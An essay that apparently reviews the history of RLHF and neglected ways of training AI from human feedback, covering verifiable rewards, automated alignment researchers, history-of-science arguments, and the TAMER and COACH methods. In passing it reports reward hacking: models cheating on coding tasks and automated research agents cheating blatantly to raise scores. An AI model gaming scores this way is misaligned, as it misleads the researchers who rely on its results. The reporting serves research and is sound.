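In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A few months earlier, OpenAI's o1 had shown the promise of training models to reason, but DeepSeek published its method and the model's weights. When a program supplies the rewards, training doesn't require human comparisons or a reward model, which are central parts of RLHF.

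Research quickly followed, and most of the 2025 and 2026 comparisons of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning use checkable rewards. By the end of 2025, Arb Research's list of critiques of work on safe reinforcement learning included *The Invisible Leash*, which examines whether training with checkable rewards can take a model beyond its initial abilities. UK AISI describes reward models as the training signal for open-ended questions whose answers can't be checked, which makes them one tool among several. It also asks for theoretical work on what happens when developers repeatedly repair coding tasks that models have learned to cheat on.

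Researchers set aside RLHF's reward models when something else worked better on mathematics and code, even though existing histories centred on RLHF. They did so before anyone had time to write a standard history of the change. A success can therefore redirect a field within months, without help from textbooks, and ChatGPT's success may likewise explain the attention RLHF received afterwards.

The move also required fairly little change, because a team with software for RLHF could replace the reward model with a program that checks answers and keep much of the rest. Interactive shaping would have needed a different interface, with a person present during training. Inherited software can thus preserve a method's advantage even among people who know the alternatives, and this lock-in doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the past.

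### Whether AI researchers make dropped ideas cheaper to test

Some ideas may go untried only because no researcher is free to work on them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. They built AI agents that propose ideas and run experiments, and set them to work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Each method was scored by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, with 1 meaning it closed the whole gap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents reached 0.97 on a chat dataset after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At that rate, 100 hours on a neglected method would cost about $2,200.

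*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied such agents to ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed both training methods and data. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 20% for human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. These figures somewhat favour the agents, because they compare the agents' best ideas after repeated testing with the average human idea. But the best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

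This should make many experiments with demonstrations and critiques cheaper, since public examples already exist and models can write more. It helps less with interactive shaping, because the $22 an hour was for computing and a live trainer's time costs as much as before. Agents could train against a simulated person, as Baur and colleagues did, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is. The agents also need a score to improve. If the main benefit of live approval were that a person could correct a system halfway through a task, most benchmarks wouldn't measure it.

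Someone would still have to check the results. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies from Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes. Researchers who read the logs often came away with wrong impressions. The agents sometimes cheated blatantly to raise a score, and the scores often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve. A negative result from such a run would be a poor reason to abandon a method a second time.

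Using many agents doesn't guarantee independent opinions either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that agents share weights, training processes and data, so their errors are correlated, and that human researchers share biases too. Since language models favor highly cited papers, agents that choose their own starting points may well begin with RLHF. Anyone who wants agents to test TAMER should probably give them the TAMER paper.

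### How strong the causal evidence is

The evidence that histories built around ChatGPT steer research is weak. Ouyang and colleagues used an account of the past to support an agenda, and at least one researcher put a similar account next to a list of RLHF projects. But no participant reports choosing a project because of a history, and much of the pattern was in place before ChatGPT. Results, money, software and the careers of the people who write agendas explain most of the rest. Histories probably affect newcomers, who know less of the older work, though the effect may be small.

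Better evidence wouldn't be hard to get. A university could randomly give new students one of two histories of equal length, one focused on ChatGPT and one covering all the lines of research, and then ask them to rank project proposals. A difference in the projects they had started months later would be more convincing than a difference in their rankings that same afternoon.

UK AISI could count how many of its 800 applications proposed work on demonstrations, live approval or written critique, and compare that with the number it funded. If hardly anyone applied, the cause lies with researchers or the wording of the call, but if many applied and few succeeded, it lies in the selection. UK AISI had planned to reopen applications in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, so there may not be a second round to compare.

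The machine learning conference ICLR publishes its reviews, so anyone can count how often reviewers ask for RLHF or DPO as a baseline and check whether they ever ask for interactive shaping.

AI agents make it easy to test whether the standard history influences research choices. A team could give identical agents the same problem and budget, change only the history in their instructions, and record which methods they try first. The result would apply only to agents, but they now do a growing share of the research.

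## Arguments from the history of science, and past cases

Histories built around ChatGPT may mislead researchers about the methods that earlier researchers dropped, even if these histories have little effect on what researchers choose to work on. For nearly a century, historians, philosophers and economists have questioned the natural assumption that a method nobody uses must have failed. Most of their arguments were not made with AI in mind, but they bear on whether the older ways of learning from people deserve new work.

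### Writing history from the winning side

The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield gave Whig history its name in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). He was criticizing historians who described English history as the steady growth of liberty, with Protestants and the Whig party always on the right side.

Whig historians start from something they value in the present, such as religious liberty, and look back for people who seem to have wanted it. But people in the past had their own aims, and often nobody planned the outcome. Butterfield thought religious liberty came out of a long struggle in which neither Protestants nor Catholics set out to tolerate each other. A historian who credits the Protestants mistakes one side of the struggle for the cause of its result. Butterfield concluded that selecting the past by its likeness to the present makes an account of causes false as well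 as incomplete. He also thought that histories become more Whiggish as they get shorter, because writers cut the complications first.

The remark about length fits the shrinking related-work sections of RLHF papers very well. The argument about causes fits less well, because Christiano's team did set out to train systems on human judgements, and succeeded. The clearest Whig error in the history of RLHF was crediting RLHF for text-davinci-002 because RLHF was OpenAI's best-known technique.

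Thomas Kuhn made a related argument about textbooks in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Scientists and laypeople learn a science's history mainly from its textbooks. After a major change, authors rewrite them around the new problems and methods, and keep only the older work that seems to contribute to these. Earlier scientists then appear to have worked on today's problems by today's rules, so readers don't see the change and the science seems to have grown by steady addition. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes Kuhn's remark that this happens "partly by selection and partly by distortion".

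Lambert's textbook is a mild example. It treats TAMER and COACH as an early stage of RLHF, although their inventors were working on live training for its own sake. But RLHF was hardly a revolution in Kuhn's sense, since the 2017 paper scaled up an approach that it credited to others.

Kuhn thought scientists' neglect of history was probably useful to them. A student who read the classics would find other ways of looking at current problems, but also many problems and standards that the profession had discarded. For the same reason, a newcomer who wants to train a chatbot this year may be better off with the short history built around ChatGPT.

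### Explaining winners and losers by the same causes

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor required that true and false beliefs be explained by the same kinds of cause. He rejected the way people often explain a success by its merits and a failure by its circumstances, or the other way round. Scientists come to hold any belief, true or false, through a process involving training, experiments, arguments and reputations. Someone who explains an accepted belief just by saying that it is true never examines that process, and so can't tell whether it would also have led people to accept a false belief.

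Under Bloor's rule, a historian has to consider both results and money when explaining why RLHF spread and why interactive shaping stayed small. An admirer of RLHF might explain both outcomes by how well each method worked, while an admirer of shaping might explain them by funding, which OpenAI had and shaping lacked. RLHF had strong results and a company to pay for them. Shaping had reasonable results on simple tasks, along with a cost problem that Christiano's team could express in dollars per hour.

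Olazaran goes further, arguing that technical superiority cannot explain how a scientific controversy ended, because the controversy settles which side counts as superior. This follows only if "superior" means "judged superior". How often a trained robot reaches the door does not depend on anyone's judgment, and researchers who watch it may change their minds because of what they see. It makes more sense to keep Bloor's rule and count performance as one possible cause of what researchers believed, for the losers as well as the winners.

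### Defences of judging the past by the present

Butterfield's critique of Whig history is easy to fault in places. In a column published by the American Historical Association (2012), the association's president partly defended Whig history and pointed out that Butterfield hadn't cited any of the Whig historians he criticized. *Whigs and Stories* (Jardine, 2003) compares the critique with Butterfield's later book on the origins of modern science, which praised the Scientific Revolution in terms any Whig historian would have accepted.

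A more practical defence is that history should be useful to the people whose subject it describes. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog recount two disputes about this in *The Missing Interdiscipline*. In 2014 Viktor Blåsjö complained that professional historians of mathematics had kept high standards but no longer wrote anything of interest to mathematicians, students or teachers. Michael Fried replied that historians should try to understand the past with as little influence from the present as possible, and that the work Blåsjö wanted was really mathematics. In computing, Donald Knuth objected when historians turned from technical questions to social ones. He wanted to learn from how earlier programmers had made discoveries and how they had failed. Thomas Haigh answered that computer scientists would get such histories only if they helped write them and created jobs and funding for the work.

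Present knowledge can also improve a historical explanation. Participants in a failed project often can't tell whether their idea was wrong or their equipment was too weak, but someone who knows what the idea later required can work it out.

This supports judging old methods by what we now know, but not by what we now use, which is a much easier standard to apply. A history that covers only the methods in use may serve its readers well, as long as they don't conclude that everything it left out had been tried and found inadequate.

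### Recovering abandoned knowledge

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) that history can add to scientific knowledge itself. He calls this work complementary science. Specialists can't make progress if they question everything, so they take some things for granted and leave some questions alone. Some of those questions were good ones, and some of the results they set aside were correct. Specialists have little reason to go back to these questions and results, so historians and philosophers can contribute by doing it.

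Chang's best-known example is the boiling point of water. Early experimenters found that it varies with the material of the vessel and the amount of air dissolved in the water. Most people now learn that pure water at normal pressure boils at exactly 100 °C. Chang repeated the old experiments and found the same variations.

In a later essay, which Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog discuss, Chang distinguishes this from the more ordinary use of history to help scientists understand ideas they already accept. Learning history can also help people see that a science could have developed differently. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog give the example of Frank Rosenblatt, who built his perceptron, an early neural network, as a physical machine in the late 1950s because special hardware was then more efficient than a program on a general computer. If that had remained true, machine learning might have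 faced different problems.

Chang's argument is sound, but it shows only that neglected work can contain something true. The boiling experiments recovered something true, but thermometers went on working as before. A training method must be useful enough to justify the resources it takes, as well as correct. The argument best supports ideas that nobody tested in the first place, such as the proposal by Ziegler's team that people should describe what was wrong with a summary.

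### How an early lead can decide the outcome

The economist Brian Arthur showed how a technology can win without being the best. He set out his model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. People arrive in random order, and each permanently adopts whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adoption of a technology makes that technology more valuable to later adopters, for instance because its makers learn from experience and improve it.

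Suppose the people who prefer B value it 5 units more than A, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to an option's value. They will choose A if

0.1 × (number who chose A − number who chose B) > 5

that is, once A leads by more than 50 adopters. From then on both groups choose A, its lead keeps growing, and nobody chooses B again. Economists call this lock-in, and it is a strong form of path dependence, in which early and possibly accidental choices make later alternatives harder to adopt.

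Until then the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. If A's supporters also prefer their technology by 5 units, each side has an even chance, and it takes about 2,600 adopters on average before one side wins. If A's supporters prefer it by 10 units, they will hold out until B leads by more than 100, so A wins about two times in three. Even an observer who knows everyone's preferences can't predict the winner with certainty, because the outcome depends on the order in which adopters arrive.

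The worse technology can also win without luck. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, and technology A is worth 10 units at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B starts at 8 and gains 0.3.

| Earlier adopters | Value of A if they all chose A | Value of B if they all chose B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 20 | 38 |

The first person chooses A because A is worth 10 and B is worth 8. Everyone after that also chooses A, since B never gets the adopters who would improve it. Each person chooses sensibly given the options, but after 100 people A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 38 if they had all chosen it instead of staying at 8.

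B is 12 units behind at this point, so a subsidy of 11 won't change anyone's choice. But a larger one, kept up until about 40 people had chosen B, would make B the better option without further help. Arthur warned that this leaves a government little room to balance the two, because a subsidy big enough to revive the loser may drive out the winner.

The model assumes that a technology keeps becoming more valuable as more people use it. If the improvements level off, both technologies can survive. They also tend to share the market if popularity makes a technology more expensive, as when engineers run out of good sites for dams. The model shows only that an inferior technology can win, so arguing that one did requires evidence about how good the losing technology would have become.

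That evidence is often disputed. Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in 1873 to stop typing bars from jamming. Arthur considered it plainly inefficient for modern typing and cited a report that the rival Dvorak layout was 35% faster. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later argued that the evidence for Dvorak was poor.

Arthur thought that the most common kind of lock-in was simpler than his model. People choose a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, too much equipment and too many habits depend on it. His examples include the narrow gauge of British railways. Gauge is an especially clear case because each railway benefits from using the same gauge as the lines it connects to, as the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains.

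RLHF benefited from shared software and data much as Arthur describes, but any lock-in seems weak, since laboratories adopted checkable rewards within months. If lock-in affects any of the older lines of research, it probably affects interactive shaping most, because that approach fits the existing software least.

Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) describes a related kind of luck, in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. In Arthur's model the winner's advantage comes from its own adopters, but in Hooker's account it may come from an unrelated industry, such as video games. A change in that industry can then revive an idea without any effort by its supporters. Hooker's argument shares a weakness with Arthur's, because an idea that fails on today's chips might also have failed on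 different ones.

### Perceptrons: dropped twice, and revived twice

A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such systems cannot compute. The usual example is "exclusive or", which should give 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on.

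Call the weights v and w and the threshold t. The output must be 0 when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. It must be 1 when either input is on alone, so v and w must each be greater than t. But then v + w is also greater than t, so any weights that meet these conditions make the perceptron output 1 when both inputs are on, when it should output 0.

An extra layer of units between input and output removes the limit, but researchers disagreed about whether anyone could train such a network to do something useful. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examines how people came to believe the proofs had shown that further progress was impossible. He argues that this "official" reading resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Its leaders had gained authority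 and control over resources, and the official history made that look deserved. Researchers in the area could have read the same proofs differently.

Funding was unequal. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how the US defence research agency now called DARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, much of which went to Minsky. For about three decades, symbolic AI groups at a few elite universities received millions a year with few conditions.

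Hardware was also an obstacle. In a comment under *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong post, a reader argues that neural networks could not have succeeded twenty years earlier because they need many connections working in parallel, and the silicon for this would probably have been unaffordable. Early computers needed very little silicon because they reused the same small circuits for everything. The comment is one person's engineering judgement, but later events support it.

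Neural networks returned in the 1980s, when David Rumelhart and others popularized backpropagation, a way of training networks with several layers. According to Koch and Peterson, they had fallen out of favour by the early 2000s because they were slow and awkward to train and other methods worked just as well. They came back for good after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest with an error rate more than 10% lower than any competitor's. Its design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a 1989 network, but it had 60 million parameters to LeNet's roughly 10,000. Its makers could train a network that large because they used graphics chips designed for video games.

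The case supports Hooker more than Olazaran's stronger claims. Funding and authority probably explain why so few people kept working on neural networks in the 1970s, and why people took a proof about simple perceptrons to rule out complicated ones too. But an earlier change of opinion would not have produced graphics chips or a million labelled images. If more researchers had persisted, they might have invented backpropagation sooner and then had to wait for the hardware.

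People who revive a neglected method can write success-centered history too. Olazaran also found that people rewrote the official history after the neural network revival, giving Minsky and Papert a new role. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website The Daily Papert, Papert complained that the standard version had cast him in a romantic story, and that its fairy-tale quality added to the excitement around neural networks.

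### Light-water reactors: a naval design on land

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water, or "light water", to cool the reactor and slow its neutrons. Engineers also developed reactors that are cooled by gas or use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, uses the history of these reactors to illustrate Arthur's theory. He reports that light water was considered inferior to other technologies yet came to dominate the market, largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily.

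The US Navy wanted compact reactors for submarines. When the US government wanted a civilian power station quickly, adapting a naval design was the fastest way to get one. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* describes how the team led by Admiral Hyman Rickover, head of the Navy's reactor programme, did this at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The plant was running less than four years after construction began. Commercial firms followed with light-water reactors of their own, and the industry had years of experience with them by the time other designs were ready.

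Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* agrees with Cowan that the choice depended largely on factors outside the technology. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. Both gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors survived, and heavy-water plants still run in Canada and India, but neither type has recovered its early prospects.

We can be fairly sure why light water reactors got ahead, but less sure that the world lost much as a result. Nobody built the rival designs in comparable numbers, so estimates of what they would have achieved are uncertain. Some might have developed expensive faults, as many promising designs do.

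The Navy had good reasons to choose the design for submarines, but it was then adopted for power stations, where size matters much less. Preference learning is a weak parallel, because the 2017 paper's objection to demonstrations concerned robots, not text. OpenAI returned to demonstrations for InstructGPT, so the original objection didn't prevent their use for long.

### Benchmarks and the narrowing of AI research

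Koch and Peterson trace how AI research came to concentrate on building ever larger neural networks. They interviewed 45 people, including DARPA managers and researchers who had worked on the older methods, and estimated how often 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 dealt with each of five approaches to AI.

Their story begins with DARPA's disappointment in symbolic AI. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager, proposed that research groups compete for the highest accuracy on data they hadn't seen, with the funding going to the winner. In the first contest, on speech recognition in 1987, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University lost narrowly to a statistical method called a hidden Markov model. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical method won easily.

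Such benchmarks spread through the field. For about two decades they helped several approaches flourish, because researchers took seriously any method that scored well, and limited computing power kept the scores close. After AlexNet, work on neural networks grew very rapidly, while the number of papers on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson attribute part of this to career incentives. If a paper needs the best score to get published, the safest plan is to slightly improve the method that currently scores best.

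The other approaches, such as decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models, have not returned to the centre of AI research, though millions of data scientists still use them where a neural network would be impractical. Researchers have also largely replaced "learning curves" with tables that report only the final accuracy. Early machine learning papers often plotted these curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so readers could see which method learned most from little data.

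Benchmarks can also help neglected methods. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", and the contest gave them a chance that decades of argument hadn't. Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its most dramatic progress after it accepted outside goals and narrow measures, and largely because it did, but that this also led to systems that are hard to explain and expensive to run.

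Their counts can't show how good the other approaches would have become with similar investment. Part of the explanation is also technical, because neural networks kept improving with more data and computing power in a way that the other approaches did not.

### Why practitioners' histories tend to be biased

Participants wrote many of the histories of these events. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog surveyed more than 40 works on the history of machine learning and sorted them into six types. Practitioners mostly write one type, popular histories, which are personal accounts based on experience. These tend to give too much space to events close to the author, rely on anecdotes and private correspondence, focus on technology and money, and support a particular view of the field. Practitioners also write reflective essays, which often appear without peer review that could point out the author's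 biases.

Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog attribute the bias mainly to practitioners' lack of contact with historians. Practitioners have no training in historical method and no venues or colleagues that would provide it. Historians have the training but write for other readers, mostly about the social and political side of the field, so practitioners rarely read them. The events are also recent, companies keep relevant documents secret, and many authors have a stake in current arguments. A participant on one mailing list objected that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher who writes long histories of his field, was "part of history, not a historian".

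This is an informed judgement by two practitioners, who didn't measure the bias by, say, counting errors. They also sorted the works partly by the writers' backgrounds, so their survey can't separate the effect of training from that of genre. For example, a historian's memoir would also contain anecdotes.

Still, the description fits much writing about RLHF, most of which comes from people who build or study language models. Secrecy is a particular problem in this field, as the gaps in OpenAI's account of ChatGPT show. But practitioners also know things that an outsider would miss. In early 2022, an OpenAI researcher could have told a historian how the company had trained its deployed models, while an outsider, however skilled in historical method, would have had only the misleading documents.

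### The revivals we don't hear about

The revival of neural networks can distort our idea of what usually happens to abandoned methods. We hear about it because it succeeded, but we seldom hear about methods that researchers revived, tested and dropped again.

The scholars chose their cases for similar reasons. Olazaran says the neural network controversy is especially interesting because the losing side returned. Cowan picked nuclear reactors to illustrate a theory about inferior technologies winning. Cases chosen this way can show that something is possible and how it happens, but not how often.

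Suppose researchers have abandoned 1,000 methods, and later revivals make ten of them famous. If the other 990 were rightly abandoned, the chance that a randomly chosen method deserves revival is 1%. If another 190 were just as good but never got a second chance, it is 20%. The ten famous cases look the same either way, so to find out which is true, someone would have to list abandoned methods without knowing what became of them and then test a random sample. Nobody seems to have done this for AI. The nearest figure is that about one in a thousand little-cited medical papers later becomes a "sleeping beauty", but that measures how often papers are rediscovered rather than how often they deserve to be.

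The objection weakens the case for reviving old methods in general, but it applies less to a particular method whose history we know. A method that failed repeated tests under good conditions is a poor candidate for revival, but one that researchers set aside because it was too expensive or needed equipment they lacked is a better candidate if that obstacle has gone. AlexNet would have been a reasonable bet on these grounds, because its design was already known and the computing power and data it had lacked were now available. Rule-based speech recognition would not have been, because it did worse in a fair comparison and fell further behind the next year.

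### What the arguments justify

Whether an abandoned method is worth retesting also depends on the price of the test. At the rate for the automated research described earlier, 100 hours of experiments cost about $2,200. If one abandoned method in a thousand is worth reviving, testing one at random pays only if a success is worth more than $2.2 million. If a method's history raises the chance to one in fifty, that threshold falls to $110,000. The probabilities are invented, but they show why it's sensible to read about a method before testing it.

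None of these arguments justifies giving the older methods a fixed share of funding or presuming that they are as good as RLHF. Butterfield and Kuhn give reasons not to treat a method's absence from a textbook as evidence against it. Under Bloor's rule, anyone who explains the absence must look for technical causes as well as social ones. Chang adds that forgotten work may contain correct results, but leaves open whether recovering them is worth the effort.

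Arthur's model justifies more than a quick second look because it affects how the test should work. In the example with 10 and 8 units, a single trial at the start would have favoured A, and so would a trial after 100 people had adopted A. Only a trial that followed B as it gained adopters could have shown that B improved three times as fast as A. A small test of an old method against RLHF has the same flaw, because only RLHF has had years of refinement.

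Learning curves, which machine learning papers used to include, would help here. For methods that learn from people, they could plot the quality of the resulting system against hours of human time. If live approval did better than comparisons after two hours but worse after twenty, a table of final scores would show only the result at twenty hours, even though someone who wanted to train a household robot in an afternoon would care more about the first two hours.

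## Interactive shaping: training by live approval and disapproval

Christiano and colleagues did not use live approval because a paid trainer would have had to watch all of an agent's practice. That reason may no longer apply to a chatbot, which starts with most of its skills and has millions of users who react to its answers without pay. But their reactions are only useful if we know what they mean by them, and early experiments in live training found that people mean several different things.

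### What people mean by a reward

In 2000, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues tried live training in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users chat in shared rooms and act by typing verbs. *Cobot* describes how they took a program of that name, which already answered users' questions there, and let it act unprompted. Every few minutes it picked one of nine actions, such as introducing two users or starting a "roll call", a word game in which people declare that they agree with something. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and the program also treated a hug as mild approval and a spank as mild disapproval.

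In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people. Most of them gave 20 or fewer, but one, User M, gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. User M loved roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them 99% of the time for that user. Cobot kept a separate model for each person and combined the models of whoever was in the room, so User M's tastes didn't set its behaviour for everyone else.

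The experiment failed by the usual measure of reinforcement learning, because the average reward went down. Isbell and colleagues concluded that the measure was wrong. Users grew bored with things they had once enjoyed, and people whose tastes Cobot had learned saw no need to keep rewarding it. Unlike a programmed reward function, people don't always give the same reward for the same behaviour.

People also use rewards to give advice. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people train Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Trainers could send a positive or negative message at any time and attach it to an object. The instructions described these messages as feedback, yet 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, apparently to tell the robot to pick it up. The learning algorithm treated every reward as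 an evaluation of the kitchen's current state, so it couldn't use the hint. In a follow-up with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to accept guidance, and its learning improved significantly on several measures.

### How TAMER learns

TAMER stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Its inventors treated approval as a label on what the agent had just done. From these labels, the agent learns to predict how much the trainer will approve of each possible action, then takes the one it expects the trainer to like best. Knox and Stone (2009) set out the procedure as a loop in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*.

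The agent observes the situation, acts, and checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since its last action. If so, it has to work out which action the press was about, because people need at least a fifth of a second to respond. This was easy in Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece a second. It was harder in Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car rocks back and forth to get up a steep hill, because the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a press was equally likely to refer to any moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

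Suppose a press arrives just as an action ends. That action began only 150 milliseconds ago, so it gets no credit. The action before it overlaps the 400-millisecond window by 100 milliseconds and gets 25% of the credit. The two actions before that each overlap the window by 150 milliseconds and get 37.5% each.

The agent then corrects its model of the trainer. If the model predicted an approval of 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8, and the prediction moves up by a small fraction of that. If the trainer gave no signal, the model stays the same, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left satisfied. Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval, and the loop starts again. It usually doesn't need to try actions at random, because the trainer keeps disapproving of a bad action until another action has a higher predicted approval.

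In Tetris this worked very quickly. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, reported that the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game. In the 2009 experiment, nine people each had two practice runs and then trained a fresh agent, which cleared an average of 65.89 lines in its third game. The nearest program in their comparison that learned without a trainer cleared about 5 lines in its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. (A version that its developers had rejected cleared about 42 lines at that point, but it soon became worse than random play.)

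TAMER lost its early lead to the best programs, which learned nothing for hundreds of games but cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after several thousand games. Most of TAMER's trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better. These results are strong evidence that live approval can teach a passable policy in minutes, but they provide no evidence that it can teach an excellent one. The trainers didn't need to be experts. In Mountain Car, the four without a background in computer science did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better.

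### Why TAMER ignores future reward

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. At a factor of 0.99, a reward loses 1% of its value for each step of delay, and at 0 only the immediate reward counts. Programmers rarely set the factor below 0.9, but TAMER sets it to 0.

The justification is that the trainer's approval already reflects an action's later consequences. A trainer who approves of leaving a gap in Tetris for a long piece has considered the benefit of filling it later, so an agent that also added up future approval would count that benefit twice.

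There is also a practical reason, which took longer to emerge. Trainers tend to give more reward than punishment. In the cake experiment, 69.8% of all rewards were positive, and most trainers gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when the robot performed worst. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, checked the records of 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight people whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game. Thomaz and colleagues offered two explanations, which may both be right: trainers wanted to encourage the robot, or they gave up on punishment because the robot seemed to ignore it.

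Generosity is harmless if the agent cares only about the next signal, but it can ruin an agent that looks ahead. Suppose a robot one step from its goal can either finish, which earns 10 and ends the task, or walk in a circle, for which a kind trainer gives an average of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking in circles forever is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99² + … = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 50

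so the robot never finishes. With a factor of 0.9 the circle is worth only 5, and the robot takes the 10.

Knox and Stone call this the problem of positive circuits, and found it in nearly every case they examined. Using models of the approval given by 19 Mountain Car trainers, they had agents maximize predicted approval at different discount factors. At 0.99, 18 of the 19 agents ended with the worst possible score, and at 1 all of them did. These agents collected more predicted approval than the ones that reached the goal. The trainers had taught a short-sighted agent, which might have affected how they gave rewards, so Knox and Stone also had people train agents live in a small maze at five discount factors. Success again fell as the factor rose. One trainer complained that the robot hardly responded to anything except punishment.

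Knox and Stone also found a partial fix. When the robot reached the goal, they put it back at the start and let the rewards continue, so reaching the goal no longer ended them. Far-sighted agents then learned well, even with a discount factor of 0.99. This matters because an agent that has learned what the goal is can find another route if its usual path is blocked, while a short-sighted agent needs feedback on every step. In larger tasks, though, an agent can't keep all its estimates up to date and mostly revises those near its current position. When Knox and Stone imitated this limitation, trainers' tendency to give more reward than punishment caused problems again.

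### COACH and moving standards

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same approval whenever the agent takes it. Its inventors suspected that trainers instead raise their standards as the agent improves, but they hadn't tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

Researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest path that avoided green squares. The researchers had scripted all the dog's movements. In the last run, every dog avoided the green squares but took a longer route than necessary. Some workers had previously seen their dog walk straight through the green squares, while others had seen it take the same longer route or the best one. Workers rated the first step of the last run on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 among those who had seen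 the dog walk through the green squares, −18.3 among those who had seen it take the longer route, and −10.8 among those who had seen it take the best one.

So people were judging the step against what they had come to expect. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for this, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, V is about 0, so the middle action has an advantage (Q − V) of about +5. Once the agent has learned to take the best one, V is about 10 and the middle action's advantage is about −5. A trainer who follows this rule will therefore praise the middle action at first and punish it later.

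The formula also predicts that praise fades. As an agent takes a good action more often, V rises towards Q and the advantage shrinks to zero, which would explain why Cobot's satisfied users went quiet. But Sophie's trainers gave more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because they had noticed that the rewards were working.

MacGlashan's team built an algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), around this idea. Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much better or worse than usual each one turned out. In COACH the person replaces the critic. After each signal, the agent changes the parameters θ of its policy by

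Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the action, f is the trainer's feedback and α sets the size of the change. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction that makes the action more probable. Approval moves the policy that way, disapproval moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it alone. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, a standard theorem guarantees that the policy settles on a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* is the title of a 2021 paper that proves convergence for a variant, E-COACH, under the same condition. No real trainer meets the condition exactly, because that would require knowing the agent's policy, which people can only guess from its behaviour.

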